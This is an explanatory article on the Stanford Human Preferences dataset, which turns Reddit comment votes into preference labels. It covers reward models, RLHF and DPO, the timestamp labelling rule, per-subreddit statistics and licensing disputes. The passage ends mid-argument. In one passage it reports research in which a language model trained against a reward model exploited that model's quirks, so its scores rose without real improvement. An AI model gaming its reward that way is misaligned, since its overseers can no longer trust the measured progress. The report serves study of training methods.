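# The Stanford Human Preferences dataset: Reddit votes as preference labels and as a test of alignment methods

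## Preference data and how language models are trained on it

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a public collection of 385,563 pairs of human-written answers to questions posted on Reddit, a forum divided into topic communities called subreddits. Each pair has a label showing which answer the community's votes favoured. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built the dataset, and Stanford released it in 2023 for training and evaluating language models. The questions come from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

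A language model's initial training, on a very large body of text, teaches it only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a question at this point, it may simply continue with more questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the training that follows, gives the usual order today. The model first imitates good answers, then trains on people's preferences between answers, and then on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. SHP belongs to the preference stage. No program can check which of two replies to a worried pet owner is better, so the training signal has to come from somebody's judgement.

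### From a pair to a probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label saying which answer somebody preferred. To learn from such labels, researchers need a rule that connects them to the quality of the answers. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a number r, the reward, and makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend on the gap between the two rewards:

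```
p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))
where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Suppose someone asks why their bread came out dense, and answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of 100 people would pick A. With a gap of 3, it predicts 95 of 100, and with no gap, 50. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73, because only the difference matters.

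Under this model, the 27 people who pick B are not mistaken but part of the expected spread, and a dataset with one label per pair records a single draw from it. The model also assumes that everybody shares one scale of quality, a strong assumption for votes from 18 communities with different habits. It can fit well on more uniform data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked it on HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's dataset of choices between chat replies. When they trained a reward model on helpfulness choices alone, the share of choices it predicted correctly at each reward gap was close to the sigmoid curve.

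### Imitation, reward models and DPO

In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training raises π(y|x), the probability that the model assigns to that answer, by minimising −log π(y|x). A team that has only preference pairs can use the preferred answer of each pair as the example, but training then does not use the rejected answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) note that the SFT loss also does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

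Preference pairs carry the missing information, and the older way to use them begins with a reward model. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the other, its loss is the Bradley-Terry probability under a negative logarithm:

```
loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )
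```

In the bread example, the loss is 0.31 if A is the preferred answer and 1.31 if B is. Over many thousands of pairs, minimising the loss raises the rewards of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training maximises has a second term:

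```
r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]
```

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β controls how strongly π is penalized for drifting from that copy. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Bai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from fitting the peculiarities of a single reward model.

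Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model π* is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its reward:

```
π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
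```

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

```
r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π*, yields the DPO loss:

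```
loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ]
                   − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )
```

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π(y|x) is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the frozen starting model, and β controls how far π may move from π₀. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.5 the sigmoid rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. With β at 0.1 the same change raises the sigmoid only to 0.53, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to fit the label equally well.

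DPO's appeal is largely practical. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once and DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). SFT followed by DPO is now a common recipe. Each step of DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the model currently orders differently from the label. This speeds up learning when the label is right, but it also gives extra weight to mislabeled pairs that the model had ordered correctly, which matters for a dataset built from votes. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data and weak on prompts unlike those in training, whereas a separate reward model can smooth out some of the noise.

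### Measuring whether the training helped

A falling loss shows that the model fits the pairs better, but not that its own answers have improved. To measure that improvement, researchers mostly report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer.

Preference labels can come from people. OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, the dataset Stiennon and colleagues used, contain 64,832 choices by hired labellers between short summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such choices to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

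The judge is now more often another language model. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 on the same summarization task and measured win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. They also compared GPT-4 with human raters, and the results give some reason to be careful with small differences. When DPO and PPO summaries were compared directly, people preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary covered the important points, and 54% when also told to judge which was more concise, so the wording of the instructions changed which method it favored. Still, GPT-4 agreed with individual people on about 67 to 70% of those comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65%.

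Results for a newer judge are similar. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two authors labelled 50 comparisons of helpfulness. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, agreed with one of them on 72% and the other on 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other on 80%. Language-model judges can also favour an answer because of its position, so Banerjee and colleagues randomise the order.

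A reward model can instead score the trained model's answer and the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses the term "gold reward accuracy" for the share of prompts on which the trained model scores higher. A share of 50% means no improvement. Because the trained model is compared with its own starting point, a strong SFT model leaves less room for a gain. The choice of judge matters here too. When Afzali and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF's human labels, it beat its SFT version on 56.9% of prompts according to the reward model, but on 43.9% according to GPT-4.

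### Where the labels come from

The training methods above can use any labeled pair, but what a model learns depends on how the pairs were labeled. SHP's pairs were labeled very differently from those in the datasets researchers usually compare it with.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its language models and choose between two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition, and it dropped comparisons where the worker reported only the weakest degree of preference. Most of the experiments used a part of the data with about 96,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm. Each label is one person's answer to an explicit question, and people often disagree.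 Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's labellers for TL;DR, who had detailed instructions and regular feedback, agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time, and those researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement between 60% and 80% is therefore ordinary for human preferences, so a model that predicts 70% of labels correctly is not obviously failing.

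UltraFeedback uses a language model instead of people to judge answers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then saw the four answers together and graded each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written standards for each grade and giving a reason with each score. A widely used version of the dataset turns these scores into pairs by taking the best-scoring answer as preferred and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. This method produces consistent labels, but they reflect GPT-4's preferences, which may not match people's. In a partial test of how well they match, a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on these grades alone picked the human choice in 66.7% of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs.

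SHP's labels come from votes that Reddit users had already cast for their own reasons, without being asked which answer was more helpful. SHP's makers inferred preferences from the comments' scores, keeping only pairs in which the preferred comment was not posted earlier than the other. Each label therefore combines the votes of many people, whereas an HH-RLHF label records one worker's choice. Combining votes may even out individual quirks, but it cannot remove habits that the voters share, and Banerjee and colleagues report that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness. The answers also differ from those in HH-RLHF, so a model that imitates SHP's preferred answers is imitating forum comments rather than an assistant's replies.

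### What "harder" can mean

Afzali and colleagues call SHP "a more complex preference dataset" than the others they used. A claim that SHP, or one of its communities, is harder can mean at least three things, each with a different kind of evidence.

Calling a dataset difficult can mean that its labels are less predictable. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), whose techniques SHP's makers used, measures how much information about the label a given family of models can extract from the input. The less they can extract, the harder the dataset is for that family, so the same votes can be hard for a small model to predict and easier for a large one.

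"Harder" can also mean that, after training on the preference pairs, the model's answers beat those of its SFT starting point by a smaller measured margin than on other datasets. SHP win rates in the mid-fifties, where 50% means no change, are an example. Noisy labels, a strong starting model, or a judge that can barely tell the two answers apart would each produce such results.

The difficulty may instead come from poor transfer between communities. Stanford warns that a model trained to predict votes in one subreddit will do badly in an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on askculinary, a cooking forum, and tested on askcarguys, where people ask about cars. This can happen even when each community's votes are easy to predict on their own. If cooks reliably reward one kind of answer and mechanics another, a model can learn one forum's preferences well and still fail on the other.

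## What the dataset contains

SHP is a set of text files on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. Each of the 18 subreddits has its own folder, with separate files for training, validation (checking a model while it trains) and final testing. Researchers can load all the communities together, or train on one and test on another to study transfer between them. Each line contains one preference pair, divided into named fields.

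### One record

Stanford's example of the format is a pair of comments from the askculinary subreddit. In November 2021, a user asked how to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. They had about ten pounds to do that weekend and had been using tweezers. Comment A suggests Pectinex, an enzyme product that loosens the tissue holding fruit together, and explains how cooks use it on citrus. Comment B is about how quickly raspberry stains fade from a dress.

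| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `post_id` | qt3nxl | Reddit's identifier for the question |
| `domain` | askculinary_train | the subreddit and the file the pair belongs to |
| `upvote_ratio` | 0.98 | share of the votes on the question that were upvotes |
| `history` | the raspberry question | the post's title followed by its text |
| `c_root_id_A`, `c_root_id_B` | hkh25sc, hkh25lp | identifiers of the two comments |
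| `created_at_utc_A`, `created_at_utc_B` | 1636822112, 1636822110 | posting times, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `score_A`, `score_B` | 340, 166 | 1 plus upvotes minus downvotes |
| `human_ref_A`, `human_ref_B` | the enzyme reply, the stain reply | full text of the comments |
| `labels` | 1 | 1 if A is preferred, 0 if B is |
| `seconds_difference` | 2 | how much later the preferred comment appeared |
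| `score_ratio` | 2.05 | preferred comment's score divided by the other's |

The label is 1 because comment A has the higher score and was not posted before comment B. The names A and B are assigned at random, so about half the labels are 1 and the order of the comments doesn't indicate which one is preferred.

A preference model should be given only the question and the two comments. The scores and posting times would reveal the label, because the preferred comment in SHP always has the higher score and is never the earlier one. Researchers use these other fields to select or sort pairs. They might train only on pairs with a score ratio of 2 or more, or report accuracy separately for narrow and wide score margins.

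The record leaves out some information a researcher might want. A score of 340 means 339 more upvotes than downvotes, which could be 339 upvotes and no downvotes, or 400 upvotes and 61 downvotes. The `upvote_ratio` field doesn't resolve this because it covers votes on the question, not the comments. The question links to a picture of what the asker had in mind, but the record includes only its web address. Comment B refers to a dress that the question never mentions. Voters could look at the picture and read the rest of the thread, so they may have understood remarks that appear irrelevant in the text a model receives.

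The dataset's creators made few other changes to the text. They expanded subreddit-specific abbreviations, such as "CMV" to "Change my view that". For links in comments, they kept the link text and removed the URL.

### The 18 communities

Stanford chose subreddits by four criteria:

1. The subreddit is well known, with at least 100,000 subscribers.
2. Its posts normally ask a question or give an instruction.
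3. Its members value replies for how helpful they are.
4. Replies have to rest on something objective and not only on personal experience. By this standard askscience qualifies and AskAmericans does not.

Of the four criteria for choosing subreddits, only the subscriber count is a measurement. The other three are the makers' judgements, and some of the chosen subreddits fit them loosely. People in asksciencefiction ask how fictional worlds work, so an answer can be faithful to a film but has no other facts to support it. In changemyview, a poster states an opinion and invites others to argue against it, so a "helpful" reply is a persuasive one.

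| Subreddit | Training | Validation | Test | All pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| askengineers | 57,096 | 3,154 | 2,638 | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| askculinary | 45,710 | 2,094 | 2,563 | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| askbaking | 44,007 | 2,096 | 1,544 | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| changemyview | 38,173 | 1,637 | 1,836 | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| askacademia | 31,450 | 2,095 | 1,708 | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| asksciencefiction | 29,382 | 1,576 | 1,987 | 32,945 | 8.5% |
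| legaladvice | 21,170 | 1,106 | 1,011 | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| explainlikeimfive | 19,592 | 1,014 | 1,070 | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| askscience | 13,316 | 899 | 977 | 15,192 | 3.9% |
| askphilosophy | 10,307 | 608 | 677 | 11,592 | 3.0% |
| askhr | 8,295 | 641 | 395 | 9,331 | 2.4% |
| askphysics | 7,364 | 409 | 587 | 8,360 | 2.2% |
| askdocs | 6,449 | 315 | 455 | 7,219 | 1.9% |
| askanthropology | 3,910 | 203 | 268 | 4,381 | 1.1% |
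| askvet | 3,300 | 170 | 224 | 3,694 | 1.0% |
| askhistorians | 3,264 | 113 | 164 | 3,541 | 0.9% |
| askcarguys | 3,227 | 159 | 117 | 3,503 | 0.9% |
| asksocialscience | 2,706 | 147 | 188 | 3,041 | 0.8% |
| All | 348,718 | 18,436 | 18,409 | 385,563 | 100% |

The domains vary widely in size. askengineers has 62,888 pairs, about 20 times as many as asksocialscience, which has 3,041. The four largest domains hold about 53% of the total, and the two about food, askculinary and askbaking, hold a quarter. The five smallest hold less than 5%. A model trained on the whole pool learns mostly from discussions of engineering and cooking and from arguments about opinions, and its overall accuracy could be high even if it failed completely on veterinary questions.

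A model's accuracy on a single small domain is also hard to measure precisely. If a model predicts 70% of askcarguys' 117 test pairs correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. For the same accuracy on askengineers' 2,638 test pairs, it is under 2 points. Both figures assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The pairs are not independent because one question can produce many of them. A question with five usable comments can yield up to ten pairs, and each comment can appear in four. SHP cannot contain more than 135,000 questions, because it draws at most 7,500 posts from each of 18 subreddits. *Predicting Helpful Responses*, an early notice of the dataset by Stevens, mistakenly gave its size as 385,000 posts, which is the number of pairs.

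### Keeping questions out of two splits

The training file contains the pairs from 90% of each subreddit's posts, and the validation and test files contain the pairs from 5% each. All pairs from a post go into the same file, so the questions and comments in the test file don't appear in the training file. If the pairs had been shuffled individually, nine of the ten pairs from a five-comment question might have gone into the training file and one into the test file. A model could then have learned in training that one comment beat the others and predicted the test label by recognising that comment, without learning what makes an answer good.

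The proportions are only approximate because some posts have far more comments than others. The test file, for example, contains 3.2% of the askbaking pairs and 7.0% of the askphysics pairs.

Although the data is split by post, similar questions can appear in both the training and test sets. The makers found many posts by searching Reddit for ones similar to the site's most popular posts, so two people's nearly identical questions about dense bread could end up in different sets. High test accuracy may be partly due to this overlap.

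### SHP beside HH-RLHF and ELI5

Stanford compares SHP with HH-RLHF and with ELI5, a dataset that Facebook AI Research made in 2019 from questions and answers on Reddit.

| | SHP | HH-RLHF | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Reddit users | language models | Reddit users |
| Form | one question, one reply | conversation of several turns | one question, one reply |
| Preference label | many users' votes | one crowdworker's choice | none, only scores |
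| Subjects | 18, labelled | not labelled | 3 subreddits |
| Size | 385,563 pairs | 91,000 pairs | 270,000 questions |

The figure of 91,000 for HH-RLHF apparently counts only the part about helpfulness.

The differences between SHP and HH-RLHF affect what a model can learn from each. SHP's answers include things a language model would rarely write, such as jokes, personal anecdotes and replies of a few words. Its longest inputs run to about 10,100 tokens, against 1,500 in HH-RLHF. A model can learn from HH-RLHF how to follow up on what a user said two turns earlier, but not from SHP, which uses only comments that reply directly to the question. SHP records the community each pair came from, so a researcher can check whether a model does well on physics and badly on law. HH-RLHF has no subject labels for this. Stanford describes the two datasets as complementary, and recommends HH-RLHF's harmlessness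 data for reducing harmful output, since SHP's labels concern only helpfulness.

ELI5 is closer to SHP in content. Its questions come from explainlikeimfive, askscience and AskHistorians, which also supply about a tenth of SHP's pairs. ELI5 gives each comment's score but no preference labels. Scores alone are not enough to infer them, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. SHP's main addition is the posting times. ELI5's questions date from 2012 to 2019 and SHP's from before 2023, so the datasets may share some questions. Anyone who trains on ELI5 and tests on SHP may want to check for duplicates.

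### SHP-2

Ethayarajh and Zhang, joined by Shabnam Behzad, had released a successor, *SHP-2*, by July 2023. It has 4.8 million pairs, over twelve times as many as SHP, from 129 domains. Seventy of these are subreddits, including all 18 in SHP. The other 59 are sites on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and cover subjects such as mathematics, Linux and bicycles.

The selection criteria are almost the same, though a StackExchange site needs only 50,000 subscribers. The objectivity requirement seems to have been applied more loosely, since the new subreddits include moviesuggestions, suggestmeabook and ifyoulikeblank, where people ask for recommendations and the best answer depends on taste.

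To be included, a Reddit question needs a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, as in the original SHP. A StackExchange question needs only 5, and its comments can have any score except zero, including negative scores. The stated reason is that StackExchange has stricter moderation, so a comment with a negative score there is probably wrong rather than abusive, which makes it a useful example of what people reject. Scores start from 0 on StackExchange and from 1 on Reddit. The StackExchange data may include posts that were edited before the comments were written, while the Reddit data has no edited posts.

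One StackExchange record comes from a forum for academics. The asker has anonymously reviewed somebody's paper and wants to know what to say if the author asks about it. One reply has a score of 5, and the other, posted more than six hours earlier, has a score of 2. The score ratio of 2.5 is higher than in the raspberry example, but the difference is three votes instead of 174. A ratio cutoff applied to both halves of SHP-2 could therefore keep this pair and drop the raspberry one. Negative scores cause another problem. The makers describe the ratio as always at least 1, but dividing 5 by −1 gives −5, and dividing −1 by −3 gives a third. Unless they computed the ratio differently for such pairs, a filter that sets a minimum ratio will discard clear preferences.

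StackExchange records also contain the authors' usernames and links to the question and replies, while SHP's Reddit records do not name anyone. StackExchange records probably include these details because the site's content is under the CC BY-SA licence, which lets people reuse it if they credit the authors and share any adapted version under the same terms.

### Licence, Reddit's terms and availability

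SHP has no formal licence. The Hugging Face repository, Stanford NLP's *SHP*, has no licence tag, and the licence section of the dataset's description does not state what users may do with the data. In that section, Stanford says it scraped Reddit under the site's API terms (the rules for programs that request data), without contacting Reddit or signing an agreement. Under those terms, Reddit users owned their comments, and Reddit gave developers revocable permission to "copy and display" them, which developers could not pass on. On that reading, Stanford had no rights in the comments to license. Stanford cites as precedent Facebook's release of ELI5 without a licence and Anthropic's report of scraping Reddit for preferences, though Anthropic never published the data.

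That was in March 2023. By July, when the makers wrote the licence section for SHP-2, Reddit's terms were stricter. The makers state that they collected the data under a "historical version" of the terms. They also quote the newer wording, which grants no right to use comments for "training a machine learning or artificial intelligence model" without the rightsholders' express permission. Thousands of people wrote the comments and hold those rights, so asking them all is impractical. The makers add that the law on training with public data varies by country, and cite Japan as a place where it is legal. StackExchange's CC BY-SA licence covers only the StackExchange half of SHP-2, although at least one unofficial copy of the description applies it to the whole dataset.

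Reddit has since sold access to its content. Its best-known customer is Google, which signed a deal worth $60 million. In July 2026, Reddit was considering whether to renew that deal because AI answers in Google's search were reducing visits to Reddit, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026). Licensing brings in much less than advertising. Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026) reports that "other revenue", which includes data licensing, was $48 million out of $895 million in the third quarter. Investors still care about licensing. Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new licensing deals with its previous results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

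In June 2025 Reddit also sued Anthropic in California, alleging that the company had used bots to copy posts and train its chatbot, Claude. The complaint makes five claims under state law, including breach of Reddit's user agreement and trespass on its servers, but does not allege copyright infringement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic replied that Reddit had disguised a copyright case because it does not own its users' posts. In March 2026 a federal judge, Trina Thompson, disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that her order decides only which court will hear the case, even though parts of it read like findings of fact.

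The order matters for SHP because it weakens one line of defence. Users' ownership of their comments does not prevent Reddit from suing over how somebody obtained them, and fair use, which AI companies have relied on in copyright cases, is not a defence to a claim for breach of contract. In *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that other plaintiffs may bring similar claims, since developers have trained many models on scraped posts. SHP's makers, however, say they followed the API terms of the time, while Reddit accuses Anthropic of unauthorised access. A team that downloads SHP from Hugging Face does not access Reddit's servers, so a trespass claim would fit it poorly.

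That distinction may not protect everyone who gets Reddit's content from another source. Reddit is also suing SerpApi, a scraping company, and Perplexity, an AI search company, for taking posts from Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August that a Manhattan judge had let most of that case go ahead. Neither suit concerns SHP.

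Collecting such a dataset again would now be harder. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit planned to start testing a login-only version of the site in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. The existing files are still on Hugging Face, and Afzali and colleagues used SHP in experiments published in 2026. Hugging Face's automatic scan marks three files in the repository of SHP's successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, as unsafe, so a cautious user would check those before opening them. ELI5's page is now in a part of Hugging Face called "defunct-datasets". SHP's makers left out comments from accounts that users had already deleted, but the files are a fixed copy, so any SHP comment that someone deletes from Reddit today stays in the dataset.

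## How votes and posting times become preference labels

A comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it, so SHP uses more than scores to label which of two answers to a question is preferred.

### Why the score alone is a poor label

Nearly every reader of a discussion can see a comment posted in the first hour, but those who leave early miss one posted nine hours in. Suppose 1,000 people read an early answer and 5% upvote it, while 300 people read a later answer and 10% upvote it. If nobody downvotes either answer, their scores will be 51 and 31, because Reddit starts each at 1. A label based on the score alone would mark the later answer as worse, even though its readers upvoted it at twice the rate.

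A site's comment order can widen the gap. If the highest-scoring comments come first, early comments collect votes and rise to the top, where new readers see them first. A notice on the forum LessWrong, *new best comment sorting system*, explains that a good comment that arrives late can get stuck near the bottom. Reddit had introduced a different order, called "Best", in 2009, and LessWrong copied it to make good late comments more visible.

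Early comments still had an advantage. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, trained models on Reddit discussions from 2011 and 2012 and report that replies early in a thread are more likely to attract votes and further replies. They also note that a fairly dull comment in a very popular thread can outscore an interesting one in a quiet thread. SHP avoids comparing scores across threads by pairing only answers to the same question, but it needs the posting times to account for the advantage of early comments.

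### The timestamp rule

SHP's makers keep a pair only if greater exposure cannot easily explain the result:

```
keep "A preferred to B"  if  score(A) > score(B)
                        and  time(A) ≥ time(B)
```

The reasoning is easier to follow with the score split into two parts. Let v be the number of people who saw a comment and a the average vote per viewer, counting an upvote as +1, a downvote as −1 and no vote as 0. Then

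```
score = 1 + v · a
```

If A has the higher score, then v(A) · a(A) is greater than v(B) · a(B). If A also came later, and so had no more viewers than B, its votes per viewer must be higher. If A came first, its higher score could be due to more viewers, more approval or both, so the makers leave the pair out rather than try to correct the label. They therefore drop the example pair with scores of 51 and 31, even though the later answer was better liked.

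This argument depends on the later comment having no more viewers than the earlier one. SHP doesn't record views, so it uses posting time as a proxy. That is reasonable for most pairs but not guaranteed. A late comment that rises quickly to the top of the page may reach more readers than an older one further down, as Reddit's "Best" sort order was meant to allow. A visible high score may also attract more votes, regardless of when the comment was posted.

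The rule also applies regardless of how large the time difference is. If the scores in the raspberry example had been reversed, the pair would have been excluded because of a two-second head start that can hardly have affected the voting.

### The contradiction in SHP's documentation

Stanford describes the rule in three places, one of which reverses it. According to the introduction, comment A is probably preferred to comment B if it was written later and still has the higher score. The `seconds_difference` field is consistent with this, since it measures how much later the preferred comment appeared and is never negative. But the numbered selection criteria require that "A was written no later than B". Taken literally, that would keep the pairs in which visibility could explain A's higher score and discard the others.

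The data matches the introduction, both in the raspberry pair and in *SHP filtered MMPO*, a filtered copy of SHP's test data on Hugging Face. In the first 17 pairs of that file, which come from ten subreddits, the preferred comment is always the later one, by between 139 seconds and more than six days. The smallest `seconds_difference` in the whole file is 4.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024), likewise explains that SHP treats a comment as preferred only if it has more votes and "has not been visible for longer".

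The most likely explanation is that "no later than" was written by mistake for "no earlier than". The description of SHP-2, published four months later, repeats the sentence but includes an example that contradicts it. In the StackExchange pair about anonymous reviewing, the reply labeled as preferred has a score of 5 and appeared 23,048 seconds after the other reply, which has a score of 2. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the numbered criteria would reintroduce the bias that the dataset was designed to avoid.

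### What the rule leaves out

Suppose a question receives four answers, at hours 1, 3, 5 and 9, and their scores are 40, 12, 25 and 18. They form six pairs:

| Earlier answer | Later answer | Higher score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour 1 (40) | hour 3 (12) | earlier | left out |
| hour 1 (40) | hour 5 (25) | earlier | left out |
| hour 1 (40) | hour 9 (18) | earlier | left out |
| hour 3 (12) | hour 5 (25) | later | kept: hour 5 preferred |
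| hour 3 (12) | hour 9 (18) | later | kept: hour 9 preferred |
| hour 5 (25) | hour 9 (18) | earlier | left out |

Only two pairs survive, and in both the hour-3 answer loses. The answer with 40 points, by far the most popular, appears in neither.

SHP also leaves out any answer that is both the earliest and the highest-scoring in its thread. Such an answer can't be labeled as preferred, because every other answer came after it, and it can't be labeled as rejected, because no other answer has a higher score. Fine-tuning a model on SHP's preferred answers therefore never includes these replies, although they may well be the best in their threads.

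SHP keeps the pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. A question contributes every possible pair if scores rise steadily from the first comment to the last, and none if they fall steadily. If time and score were unrelated, SHP would keep about half the pairs on average. Early comments tend to score higher, so the real share is probably lower.

The rule also links an answer's label to its place in the thread. Barring exact ties in posting time, the first answer can only be labeled as rejected and the last only as preferred. If people who answer quickly write differently from people who answer hours later, a model may treat that difference as a sign of quality. Removing posting times from the model's input would not prevent this, because the difference would still be present in the text.

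### Which posts and comments qualify

The dataset's creators started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each subreddit, because Reddit makes it very difficult to list more. They then used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each one. This would have produced 26,000 posts per subreddit if there were no repeats, but they report at most 7,500 unique posts.

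Because of this search and the minimum score of 10, SHP draws on each community's most successful posts. This helps because popular questions bring more voters to their answers. But the dataset excludes ordinary questions that got, for example, three upvotes and one careful reply, and people probably ask assistants many questions like that.

Popular posts aren't always questions. One askscience post in *SHP filtered MMPO* invites readers to question a researcher who studies meteorites, and the two "answers" are questions for her. One is a single line about Martian meteorites, with a score of 2, and the other is a long two-part question from a PhD student, with a score of 7. The label shows which question people wanted her to answer, but not which comment was the more helpful reply, because neither comment answers a question.

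Several conditions apply to the post itself:

- It must consist of text, and not just a link to another page. A model that sees only the text could not otherwise know what the comments are about.
- It must date from before 2023. Stanford last updated its description on 1 March 2023, so voting on most of these posts had probably finished when the makers recorded the scores.
- Its author must not have edited it. An edit could make an early answer look irrelevant when it had been a good answer to the original wording. The cost is that SHP also loses posts whose authors came back to add a detail or report what worked.
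- Reddit must not have it marked as adult content.

The dataset excludes edited posts but not edited comments. In a pair from explainlikeimfive about how crusaders found clean water, the preferred comment was later extended with a note beginning "Edit: since there is a lot of disagreement", so some voters must have judged a shorter text than the one in the dataset. The note links to casualty figures for the First World War, which may also have changed how convincing the comment was.

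SHP includes only comments with a score of at least 2, which excludes those that nobody voted on and those that voters disliked on balance. Even the rejected answers were therefore liked to some extent. In another explainlikeimfive pair, about judging depth with one eye closed, the rejected answer scored 35, while the preferred one, posted 139 seconds later, scored 3,264. "Rejected" in SHP means less popular than the other answer in the pair, so a model trained on these pairs gets little practice in recognising bad answers.

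SHP also excludes posts and comments by moderators and deleted accounts, as well as comments by the person who asked the question. Moderators often post reminders of the rules, and askers often post thanks or clarifications, which aren't attempts to answer the question. But a moderator of a specialist forum may also be an expert, and SHP loses that person's answers too.

The dataset's makers collected at most 50 comments per post. A few posts attract a very large share of all comments, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of comments. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, while 500 can form 124,750. Without the limit, a few very long discussions could have dominated a subreddit's data. Stanford does not explain how the makers chose which comments to collect. If they took the first 50 that Reddit displayed, the sample leans towards comments that were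 already highly ranked.

### Many pairs from one post, but no cycles

A post in the askacademia training file illustrates how these rules work together. It asks professors not to praise students whose presentations run over time. Nine of its replies, in order of posting, have these scores:

```
5, 17, 5, 6, 7, 2, 4, 2, 7
```

Nine replies can form 36 pairs. SHP contains only the 13 in which the later reply scored higher. The most popular reply, with 17 points, appears in one pair, because only one other reply came before it. The last reply, with 7 points, appears in six. How often a reply appears in training therefore depends heavily on its posting time. Stanford warns that repeated comments make it easy to overfit, meaning that the model memorises particular texts, and suggests limiting the number of pairs per post in training.

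Many of the pairs also add no new information. Suppose SHP has a pair in which A beats B and another in which B beats C. Then

```
score(A) > score(B) > score(C)
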